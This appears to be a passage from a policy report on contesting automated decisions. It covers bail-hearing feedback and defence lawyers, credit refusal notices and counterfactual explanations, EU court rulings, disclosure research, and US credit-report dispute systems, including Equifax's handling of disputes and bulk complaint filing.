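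Feedback didn't change judges' decisions in a five-year test that Dobbie ran in two court systems, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Judges’ awareness of racial bias does not mitigate disparities* (2026). Many judges were wrong about their own release rates and about the gap between white and nonwhite defendants. The researchers gave them training and accurate figures, including figures on their own decisions. The judges' beliefs became more accurate, but the gap remained.

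That experiment concerned racial disparities, so feedback on the accuracy of overrides might work better. But judges already learn about the people they released who went on to commit crimes, and never about the people they detained who would have behaved. More feedback about failed releases alone could make them harsher. A judge who learns that one of her releases ended in an arrest should also see how many similar defendants she and her colleagues released without trouble.

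### A lawyer at the hearing

All these measures are meant to improve how the judge uses the score. A court can instead bring in someone to contest the decision. Anwar, Bushway and Engberg (2023) report in *The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings* that roughly half of US counties don't provide a defence lawyer at bail hearings. They ran a field experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which some defendants had a public defender at their first bail hearing and others didn't.

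When a defender was present, judges used cash bail and detention less. Defendants were no more likely to miss their next hearing, but rearrests for theft rose in the short term. Anwar, Bushway and Engberg calculate that a theft would have to be at least 8.5 times as harmful as a day in detention for the change to do more harm than good. A shopkeeper may be more likely to think theft is that harmful than someone who lost a job after a few days in jail.

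The lawyer changed how much people were detained, but the Dane County score did not. This doesn't prove that lawyers are better than scores in general. The two trials took place in different courts, and defence lawyers could already speak at Dane County's hearings, so that trial measured what a score adds when someone may already be contesting the decision. Lawyers and scores also serve different purposes, since a defence lawyer always argues for release, whereas a score can count for or against it.

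The increase in thefts suggests that the lawyers partly made judges more willing to release defendants of every kind, including some who stole again. If lawyers had only helped judges tell safe defendants from risky ones, releases could have risen without more crime. The experiment can't separate the two effects. A court could learn more by recording which facts the lawyer raised and comparing the outcomes of defendants released because of a new fact with those of defendants released after a general plea for leniency.

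A lawyer can do her part without understanding how the score works. She can ask the young man why he missed court, call the hospital and give the judge the answer. That takes perhaps half an hour per defendant, much longer than calculating a score, so a court with thousands of arrests a year may want to send lawyers first to the cases where the judge is inclined to detain. The court will also need another check for errors that favour the defendant, like the San Francisco man's undisclosed jail term, because a defence lawyer's duty is to her client.

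## Disclosures that an untrained reader can act on

Structured disclosure is meant to show a refused applicant the facts the bank used, because he can't point out a mistake in his file without seeing them.

For a disclosure to correct an error, the right person has to receive it, read it, understand it and have something useful to do next. If each step works for 70% of the people who reach it, only 24% of the applicants a bank wrongly refused will complete all four. Clearer wording that raised understanding to 90% would increase that to 31%. If the bank offers no way to respond, the figure is zero however clear the wording is.

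### The notice a refused borrower receives

In the United States, a lender that refuses a consumer must generally send a written notice within 30 days of receiving the completed application. This duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's text of the rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires the lender either to give its specific principal reasons or to explain that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. The second option adds a step at which people can drop out. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

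The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains how a lender can turn a credit score into reasons to give the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the passing score, and reports the factors where the applicant fell furthest below that average.

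The table applies this method to an invented applicant who scored 41 when the pass mark was 50. The bank had typed his monthly income as 210 instead of 2,100.

| Factor | What the bank recorded | His points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 210 | 2 | 12 | −10 |
| Time in current job | 4 months | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Existing debt | One car loan | 14 | 13 | +1 |
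| Payment history | No missed payments | 19 | 16 | +3 |
| Total | | 41 | 51 | −10 |

The principal reasons are income, then time in the job. A second accepted method uses the average of all applicants, which can change the order. If applicants average 11 points for income and 17 for time in the job, time in the job becomes the first principal reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

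In many machine-learning models, the effect of one fact depends on the others, so the score isn't a sum of separate points. Lenders can estimate each fact's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory. Software starts with a reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in score that each fact produces. The result again depends on the reference applicant chosen. A bank should therefore fix its method in advance and check that small changes to it don't produce different reasons.

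Even a correct reason may not help the applicant much. The commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, and allows "length of residence" as a reason. Our applicant's notice could read "monthly income; time in current job". He would probably conclude that the bank wants richer customers and give up. A usable version would read: "We used a monthly income of 210, from the pay slip you sent on 3 March. If this is wrong, send us the correct figure by 30 April and we will reconsider your application."

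### The US rules in late 2026

Federal guidance on AI in credit denials has changed, but lenders must still give reasons. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that using technology "too complicated or opaque to understand" did not excuse a missing explanation (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), it warned lenders who choose reasons from its sample checklist not to use broad labels that hide the real reason, such as "purchasing history" when the lender objected to particular purchases.

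The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. This removed the bureau's interpretation, but the regulation and commentary still require lenders to give the actual reasons, whatever kind of model they use. Lenders now have more room to argue about how much detail "specific" requires.

The CFPB also amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, which concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, not refusal notices. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the changes in October.

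A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when information from a credit bureau or similar company contributes to a refusal. The lender must then name the company, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains, and the applicant has 60 days to get more details. Applicants need the company's name because if they correct only the bank's copy, the same error may come up at the next bank. A list of factors that lowered an applicant's credit score doesn't replace the lender's own reasons for the refusal.

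DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Colorado will add to these duties from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays the law. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an organisation that relies on automated technology for an unfavourable decision about a loan, a job or a home must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. It must also explain how to find out which categories and sources of personal data it used, correct wrong data and ask for human review. A lender can put all of this in its federal notice. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that extend the duties to loan servicing and debt collection.

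Colorado's law is better than the federal rule because it gives the applicant something to do after receiving the notice. But he can have wrong data corrected, not a score or prediction, and the lender must offer human review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". If he gets neither correction nor review, only the attorney general can enforce the law. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, but the two states' thresholds differ greatly (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

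### What would have led to approval

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the applicant's facts that would have produced a different decision, such as "we would have approved this loan if your monthly income had been 1,900". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving people such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). For an applicant with facts *x*, a model *f* and a target score *y′*, software looks for altered facts *x′* that make this quantity as small as possible:

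*λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first part grows as the new score gets further from the target. The second is the distance between the real facts and the altered ones. The software raises the weight *λ* until the score is close enough to the target, and so finds the smallest change that would have worked. To measure the distance, someone has to decide how to compare a change of 100 in income with a change of one year in a job. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that fact typically varies between people.

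Counterfactuals can reveal errors because the reader may already meet the condition. If an applicant earns 2,100 and reads that an income of 1,900 would have been enough, he knows the bank has the wrong figure. But the same software might have produced a different counterfactual, that three years in the job would bring him to the 50 points he needs. If the bank sends him only that one, he won't discover the error in his income and may wait until he has the three years. A bank that uses counterfactuals should therefore print them beside the facts it recorded about the applicant.

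Counterfactual explanations are less reliable as advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) argues that a change in the data may not correspond to anything a person can do, and that one action may change several facts at once. For example, another applicant has 41 points, and his income really is too low. He finds a better-paid job and gains the nine points he was missing, but loses three because his time in the job falls to zero. He now scores 47, and the bank refuses him again.

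The model may also have changed before he reapplies. A bank that updates its model four times a year can't honestly promise that today's target will still apply in the spring. It can either honour the target for a stated period, say six months, or tell him that the counterfactual explains only the past decision. Honouring the target costs the bank money if the new model is more accurate, but a borrower who has spent months following the bank's advice has a fair claim to the loan.

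### What the European court requires

Under the EU's GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. SCHUFA, the main German credit agency, argued that it only sold scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a low score almost always led to refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

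Under the ruling, a bank can't escape these duties by having a loan officer make the final decision if she nearly always follows the score. How often she overrides it, which the bank may have treated as an internal statistic, therefore becomes evidence about the applicant's rights.

The second ruling concerned a phone contract for ten euros a month. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian operator refused the customer, known as CK, after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not properly explained the check, but it was unclear what a proper explanation would contain.

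In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the CJEU held that a credit agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person it scored can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over a formula or an account of every computing step isn't enough. The court suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

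This is a better standard than a list of factors, because a company can hardly explain how it used someone's data without mentioning the data. But CK has to ask for the explanation, and it comes after the refusal. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes research from that year that casts doubt on whether technical explanations can meet the standard at all, including a German argument that the most popular methods can't establish whether a decision was wrong. That is a serious objection to sending people lists of feature weights, but it matters less if the explanation includes the recorded facts, since CK can check those herself.

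SCHUFA responded in 2025 by announcing a simpler score, on a scale from 100 to 999, built from 12 published criteria such as the age of a person's oldest credit card. People can look up their points for each criterion and add them up, so they don't need a second program to estimate the reasons for their score. A score like this may predict slightly less well than a complex one, but a lender can measure that loss before deciding whether the clarity is worth it.

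### Labels for professionals

Professionals can use a disclosure about the system as a whole, because they see many cases and can decide when to use the system. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels* (2020), Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page label for clinicians, modelled on the information printed on medicine. It covers what the model predicts, for which patients, the data it was trained on, how well it performed and when not to use it. Their example label is for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and includes a warning not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation.

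A nurse can follow a plain warning on a label without understanding the model. An accuracy figure is harder to use, and it may have been measured at another hospital. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used commercial sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The developer had reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Michigan, the model scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. A label with the developer's figure would have been misleading there. The hospital should print its own results on the label, with the date of the test.

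Since January 2025, the US federal certification programme for health-record software has required products to give users access to 31 items of information about predictive tools that the developer supplies, including the intended use, the training data and tests of validity and fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these "model card" requirements to reduce the burden on developers. A hospital that wants the information should therefore require it in its purchase contracts instead of relying on certification.

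Clinicians might not use the label. Sendak and colleagues presented a design but did not test whether people who had the label made better decisions. A doctor with a patient in front of her is unlikely to open a page of 31 items. The committee that buys the software has more time, and the full list is better suited to its decision. The hospital could give the committee all 31 items and show the doctor only the warning that applies to her patient, for example that the developers never tested the model on children.

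### Why many disclosures fail

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue against mandatory disclosure in general in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). Lawmakers like disclosure because it is cheap and offends few people. But it works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies deliver it properly, and people read it, understand it and use it well, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider think rarely happens. Each new notice also competes with the others for attention. They doubt that simpler wording can solve this, because a complicated choice stays complicated, and they believe people mostly want advice, not data.

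*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement.

Tests of credit documents are more encouraging about understanding. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), Lacko and Pappalardo of the US Federal Trade Commission gave 819 mortgage customers either the disclosure forms then in use or a redesigned version. People answered 61% of questions correctly with the standard forms and 80% with the new one. About half of those with the standard forms couldn't identify the loan amount. Format therefore matters, though a researcher was asking these people to read the document, and nobody asks them to at home.

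People may understand a disclosure and still not act on it. From 2010, US credit card bills had to show how much a customer would save by paying off the balance in three years. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal et al., 2015) found that the disclosure increased the share of account holders paying the suggested amount by only about half a percentage point.

These studies are stronger evidence against long documents and unsolicited advice than against a refusal notice. The notice concerns the reader personally and arrives when he wants to know what happened. He only has to notice that he doesn't earn 210 a month, not compare products or forecast his spending. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies fully if the bank puts that figure on page four, beneath a description of its commitment to responsible AI.

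New York City's law on hiring algorithms is a case where the first step failed. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates have had to obtain a yearly bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The summary compares selection rates between groups. If a tool selects 50% of the group with the highest rate and 30% of another group, the second group's impact ratio is 30/50, or 0.6.

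In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so the other employers weren't necessarily breaking it. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that discloses nothing has no such tool or is hiding one.

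Enforcement did little to help candidates. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool they have never heard of. Even a candidate who finds the audit learns only that a group fared worse on average, not whether the employer should have interviewed her. The employer must explain how to request an alternative process but doesn't have to offer one.

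### Readers other than the person affected

Defenders of disclosure reply that a notice can be useful even if most recipients throw it away, because lawyers, journalists and regulators read it too. CK's dispute over ten euros a month led to a rule for the whole EU. A duty to give reasons can also improve a decision before anyone reads them. To truthfully give "time in current job" as a reason, a bank has to find out how its model reached the decision, and may discover that the decision was unsound.

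This reply holds only where the other readers can get the information and act on it. The New York students were readers of this kind, but most employers had published nothing for them. In US lending, notices go privately to millions of people, so a regulator has to collect them from the banks. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The advocacy group Better Markets objected that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Since July 2026, lawyers have also been unable to use the information to claim under Regulation B that a neutral-looking factor harms one group more than another.

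When an online platform removes a post or restricts an account, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover what the platform did, the facts it relied on, whether it used automation, the law or rule it applied, and how the user can challenge the decision. All but the smallest online platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database.

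In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million of these records, covering eight large social media platforms over the database's first 100 days. They found large differences in how platforms moderated and reported, and inconsistencies between the database and the platforms' own transparency reports, most of all for X. No individual user could have discovered this. But the database generally leaves out the disputed post, so researchers can't judge from it whether a removal was right. The user knows what the post said and can judge the removal, so the two versions complement each other.

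### Rules for drafting

Some of these rules come from tests of real documents. Designers should be less confident in the others, which are inferred from failures of existing schemes.

1. Send the disclosure automatically with the decision. A right to ask for reasons reaches only people who already suspect something.
2. Print the recorded fact, its source and its date beside each reason. "Income: 210, from the pay slip of 3 March" can expose an error that "income" can't.
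3. Give no more than four reasons, and choose them by a method fixed in advance. If a wrong fact could have changed the decision without being among the four, add a short list of the other facts used.
4. Put the next step directly below the reasons, with the deadline and the evidence the person should send. How the bank should then handle the dispute is a separate design problem.
5. Use a counterfactual only with the recorded facts beside it, and state how long the target will hold.
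6. Give professionals instructions about when not to use the system, and leave the technical details to the people who buy and test it.
7. Let an outside body decide who has to disclose, and require organisations that claim an exemption to register the claim. Otherwise silence can mean either compliance or evasion, as in New York.
8. Store the same information in a standard form for regulators and researchers, and keep it out of the letter.

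Before adopting a notice, the bank should test it on people outside the bank. It can give volunteers a mock refusal based on their own details, with one fact altered, and count how many find the error and send the right correction. The bank can then send two versions to random halves of its refused applicants. With 5,000 people in each half, both groups should contain about the same number of errors. If the first version brings in 15 confirmed corrections and the second brings in 40, the second is better, even though the bank still doesn't know the total number of errors.

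## Giving people a way to dispute a decision: the evidence from credit

An applicant who sees that his refusal notice lists his income incorrectly as 210 still needs a way to get the refusal reversed. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. An explanation alone doesn't provide this, because the applicant may learn why the bank refused him but have nowhere to send his pay slip. Human review doesn't provide it either if the reviewer rereads the same incorrect file and confirms the refusal. The applicant can contest the refusal without understanding the model if he can prove what he earns and reach someone who can change the result.

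### What a right to contest contains

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue that people should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to the system-wide checks that most US proposals favour. They distinguish contestation rules, which fix details such as deadlines in advance, from contestation standards, which establish a right and leave the details for later. A right can also be purely procedural, or it can include grounds on which a challenger is entitled to win.

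Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain fully automated decisions but hardly describes how. US law on credit files sets deadlines and states a ground for disputes, that the information is inaccurate or incomplete. An applicant with little time or money is better off under a rule with stated grounds and deadlines, because he can tell what to send and by when. But a company can meet every deadline without looking at the evidence.

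According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), the legal scholar Marco Almada calls a system "contestable by design" if its builders let users and third parties effectively seek human intervention in a decision. For the bank, this would mean recording the source of every fact, keeping the documents, and letting staff correct a fact and rescore the application. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian consultation and found that most treated contesting as an appeal after the decision. Such an appeal can fail because of something the bank did much earlier, such as deleting the pay slip.

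*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) rejects the common view that explanations of a model provide enough evidence to overturn its decisions. Suppose an explanation shows that a rejected loan applicant would have had a better chance if he had asked for more money. That seems absurd, but the paper shows that such a result reveals an error somewhere near his case, not necessarily in his own decision.

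They accept three other grounds. First, the bank may have a fact wrong, and correcting it would change the result. Second, the applicant may have evidence that the model does not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Third, equally accurate models may give him different results, because training a model involves arbitrary choices that can change the results for some individuals without changing overall accuracy. The correct decision depends on whether his true probability of repaying meets the bank's own cut-off. If the bank trained 100 such models and 30 approved him, then either those 30 or the other 70 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about him.

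This doesn't show that he deserves the loan, since 70 models still reject his application, and he can't train the models himself. It is a better reason for the bank to review his case without being asked than for it to approve the loan. He could dispute a factual error much more easily. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people enter corrected facts into the model and see the new result, so the applicant could find out in seconds whether the missing zero caused the refusal.

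### Designing the process

A notice has to tell people about the decision and their right to dispute it. The organisation must then decide who may file a dispute. If only the affected person can, people who are ill or find writing difficult will drop out. If anyone can file for them, a relative or a charity can help, but a firm can also send thousands of letters. A reasonable compromise is to accept any representative who gives a name and shows the person's permission.

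Both the applicant and the bank should have deadlines. The applicant needs time to get a letter from his employer, and the bank has to answer while the loan is still useful to him, since someone buying a flat may lose it within six weeks. Even a free process can cost an hourly worker part of a day's pay if it requires a notarised copy and an hour on hold.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* places the burden of proof on the AI's operator. That suits questions about the model, where only the operator has the evidence, but a loan applicant can prove his salary more easily than the bank can. The bank could ask him for one ordinary document and then have to show why it still refuses the loan. The reviewer should be someone who didn't make the original decision, can open the documents and has the authority to change the result.

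Whether to suspend a decision during the review depends on which mistake is harder to undo. An agency that plans to stop someone's benefit can keep paying for a few weeks and try to recover the money later. A bank can't easily lend provisionally, but it can hold the interest rate it would have offered. Suspension gives people with no case a reason to dispute, because they gain from the delay.

The rules must also cover what happens if the organisation doesn't answer a dispute. If silence counts as a rejection, the organisation benefits from ignoring people, but if the challenger wins by default, people can win by sending more disputes than it can handle. The bank could instead rescore the application with the applicant's figure and make a provisional offer, subject to a final check of the document.

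After correcting an error for one applicant, a bank can stop there or look for others affected by the same error. If its scanning software dropped a zero from one applicant's pay slip, the software probably did the same to other slips with that layout.

### How many errors a process corrects

Three shares determine the result:

share of errors corrected = share of wrongly treated people informed × share of those who dispute × share of valid disputes upheld

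Suppose a bank wrongly refuses credit to 2,000 people. It informs 90% of them, 10% of those dispute the refusal, and the bank upholds 70% of the disputes. It therefore corrects 126 refusals, or 6.3% of the total (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.7). Another 54 people dispute the refusal and lose, 1,620 know about it but don't dispute it, and 200 never hear of it. The bank's appeal statistics leave out the 1,820 errors that nobody disputed.

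| Change to the process | Informed | Dispute | Upheld | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 70% | 6.3% |
| The bank informs everyone | 100% | 10% | 70% | 7.0% |
| The bank upholds every valid dispute | 90% | 10% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Twice as many people dispute | 90% | 20% | 70% | 12.6% |
| Half of those informed dispute | 90% | 50% | 70% | 31.5% |

Doubling any of the three shares would double the result, but only the share who dispute is low enough to double. Even with perfect notice and perfect review, the bank would correct only 10% of its errors if nine out of ten people filed no dispute. Fairer review may also increase the share who dispute, because people who expect to lose have little reason to file.

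### How a credit-file dispute works

The United States has had a process like this for decades. Three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records from lenders and sell them to other lenders, employers and landlords. Anyone can dispute an entry for free. The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or can't verify.

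The borrower whose lender never recorded her March payment writes to Equifax and encloses her bank statement. According to Switch Labs' *e-OSCAR*, a software vendor's guide, an employee picks the closest of 29 main codes for the dispute and adds a brief description. The law firm Cento Law explains that the bureau sends this to the lender as an electronic form through e-OSCAR, the credit industry's shared system, and the lender returns the form with its answer.

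This process is weak because the lender checks its own records, where the payment is also missing. Unless someone looks at the bank statement, the lender will confirm its own mistake. F&I and Showroom, reporting on 2012 CFPB research, wrote that bureaus settled 15% of disputed items themselves and passed the other 85% to the companies that had supplied the data, possibly without the consumer's documents.

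The borrower may also have to dispute the same error several times. Fixing it generally means contacting both the bureau and the company that supplied the information, according to the CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* If all three bureaus list the payment as missing, she may need to send four disputes. The CFPB (2023) reported that it frequently saw people get different outcomes at each bureau, or find that the wrong item had been changed.

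### How common errors are

To count undisputed errors, researchers must check files whether or not anyone has complained. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, researchers helped 1,001 consumers review their credit reports. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and 21% had a report changed after disputing it. The changes altered 13% of participants' credit scores, and 5% of participants had errors that could have made a loan more expensive.

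About four in five people who alleged an error therefore got some change. These participants had help that most people lack, and this suggests that many more errors would come to light if someone helped people review their files. The result is an imperfect measure of how well the bureaus judged disputes, because some disputed entries may have been right and some changes may have been only partial. In 2015 the commission followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes. Of these, 84 still believed their report was wrong, and half of the 84 planned to give up their dispute.

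Later evidence is more limited. The CFPB cites a 2021 Consumer Reports survey in which 11% of participants found errors in their account information. It says the true share is probably higher because the survey over-represented groups that tend to have fewer errors.

### The case against Equifax

In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax, which was receiving about 765,000 disputes a month, to pay $15 million over how it handled them. The CFPB found that Equifax had sometimes not looked at the documents people sent, and had accepted lenders' answers even when its own information contradicted them. Equifax sent some people letters saying both that an entry was accurate and that it had deleted the entry. It also had no system to stop deleted errors from reappearing. Orrick's *CFPB fines credit reporting agency $15M for alleged violations* (2025) notes that the company's reliance on e-OSCAR and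 its own platforms limited how people could describe their disputes.

The problem may extend beyond one company. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) against Experian alleges similar deference to lenders, confusing letters and deleted entries that came back.

Equifax's failures lowered one term in the formula, the share of valid disputes it upheld. Reading the evidence properly would have been expensive but possible. At ten minutes each, 765,000 disputes a month would take 127,500 hours, or the work of about 850 people. The penalty comes to roughly $1.60 for each dispute Equifax receives in a year, while ten minutes of a clerk's time at $15 an hour costs $2.50. This fine gives a company little reason to hire the clerks unless it expects more fines.

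The CFPB also found that coding errors had led Equifax to send lenders wrong credit scores for several hundred thousand people. Someone could have checked every entry in her credit report, found no mistakes and still had the wrong score. Only tests of the software could have reliably exposed that error.

### Bulk filing and automated replies

People who can't resolve a problem with a company can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and requires a reply. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 352,000 in 2019. Credit or consumer reporting accounted for 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints. Companies closed 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received by providing non-monetary relief, such as a corrected entry, and 51% by providing only an explanation.

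Nobody knows how many of the complaints were valid, so the 40% does not measure the share of valid disputes that were upheld. The figure also depends on how companies label their replies, and in June 2026 the CFPB said that companies had been using different definitions of non-monetary relief.

The CFPB attributes much of the increase to misuse. Credit-repair firms file in bulk for paying clients, influencers urge their followers to complain, and AI tools can write and send complaints for people. Some businesses dispute accurate entries to raise a client's score, because under the deletion rule an accurate late payment may be removed if the lender doesn't verify it in time.

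Credit bureaus have also automated how they handle complaints. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that the bureaus sent some nearly identical replies more than 1,000 times. Mondaq's *Credit Reporting* describes bureau software that rejects batches of complaints that share phrases. If an honest borrower asks ChatGPT to write her complaint, it may share phrases with a credit-repair firm's complaints and be rejected with them.

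Bulk filing can also make human reviewers less useful. If the bank's 180 valid disputes arrived among 360 in total, half of the disputes its reviewers read would be valid, but if they arrived among 9,000, only 2% would be. Reviewers tend to miss what is rare, so those who spend all day rejecting weak disputes will probably reject more of the valid ones.

It is unclear how much of the complaint volume is abuse. Oliver Wyman's *CFPB online complaint portal* (2021), a fact sheet on Experian's website, reports that 84% of submissions in 2020 came from people who wrote to several bureaus on the same day, up from 57% in 2017. But the same error often appears in several bureaus' files, and much of the rise could be due to a change in April 2017, when the CFPB began letting people complain about up to four companies in one session. In 2025 companies returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected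 fraud, and one of the three national bureaus accounted for more than 90% of them. Either fraudsters targeted that bureau far more than the other two, or it applied the label more freely.

In 2026 the CFPB began requiring people who create online accounts to verify both an email address and a mobile number. It also told them to dispute errors with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* argues that these barriers deter genuine complaints and that the CFPB gave no evidence of widespread abuse. People must also wait 45 days after filing a dispute before they can complain, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026). Since the bureaus recently took more than 50 days on average to answer complaints, a borrower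 could wait over three months for an answer. The CFPB has also proposed a complaints team 40% smaller than it had at the start of 2025 (WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026)).

Asking people to go to the company first is sensible in principle, but it requires a reliable record of who has done so. Among complaints about errors and failed investigations, about 90% of consumers said they had already asked the bureau to fix the problem. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's rate was slightly higher than the rate consumers reported. Some consumers may have falsely said they had disputed first, but that wouldn't explain why the bureaus differ so much. The CFPB is considering letting bureaus send back complaints from people who haven't disputed first, and gaps in a bureau's records could then shut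 out people who have. An organisation with a similar rule should give a dated receipt to everyone who files a dispute and accept that receipt as proof.

### Who disputes and who doesn't

Credit files don't record income or education, so the evidence on who files disputes is mostly based on where people live. The CFPB's *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* found that disputes were far more common among residents of mostly Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods, younger people and people with low credit scores. In 2025, Georgia, Florida, Mississippi, Alabama and Louisiana had the most complaints to the CFPB per person. The last three are among the poorest states and have relatively few university graduates. Vermont had the lowest rate, and Georgians filed about 29 times as many credit reporting complaints per person as Vermonters.

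These figures are evidence against the assumption that only well-off, well-educated people use such a process. But state averages can't show which residents filed disputes, and credit-repair firms may be busier in some states than others. The figures also don't show whether poorer people get a fair share of their errors corrected, because a neighbourhood with twice as many disputes may have three times as many errors. To find out, researchers would have to audit files from each income and education group, as the Federal Trade Commission did for consumers in general, and count how many of the errors people had already disputed.

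### Who should do the work

A serious objection to letting people dispute decisions is that it makes victims find and prove someone else's mistakes. The borrower with the missing payment may spend several evenings on four disputes, while the lender that caused the problem fills in a form. This burden may be hardest on people with little time or confidence.

One response is to provide advocates. A debt adviser who goes through a client's file can raise the share of people who dispute, which is the lowest figure in the formula. This can go wrong when advocates earn money by disputing accurate entries, as in credit repair. A charity with a fixed budget has less reason to file weak disputes, and the bank could give the charity's advisers a direct contact who reads what they send.

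With automatic review, applicants don't have to file a dispute. The bank could reopen a refusal whenever the recorded income doesn't match the pay slip, or whenever equally good models disagree about the applicant. This can catch only problems that show up in information the bank already holds, so it would miss a payment that the lender never recorded.

People can also complain as a group. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for recognizing group rights to contest AI systems, and Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. If each wrongly refused applicant has a 6.3% chance of getting the refusal corrected, and the faulty scanner affected 50 applicants, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 96% (1 − 0.937⁵⁰). If the bank then checks its other files for the same fault, it can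 correct all 50 refusals. For a fault that affected only ten people, the chance that at least one succeeds is 48%.

That calculation assumes that people decide independently whether to dispute. If the scanner misread only pay slips from one factory, and most of its workers couldn't read the language of the notice, all 50 errors could go undisputed. The bank should therefore accept a complaint from the workers' union about the whole group, without waiting for one of them to file.

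## Appeals at very large scale: the evidence from content moderation

A borrower may spend several evenings disputing an error in her credit file. Appealing the removal of a Facebook post is easier, because the user can object in the same app, already knows what the post said, and typically gets an answer within an hour. If errors go uncontested mainly because disputing them is hard work, social media platforms should correct a larger share of their mistakes than credit bureaus do. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides evidence on this by requiring platforms to hear appeals and publish how many they receive.

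### The ladder of appeals

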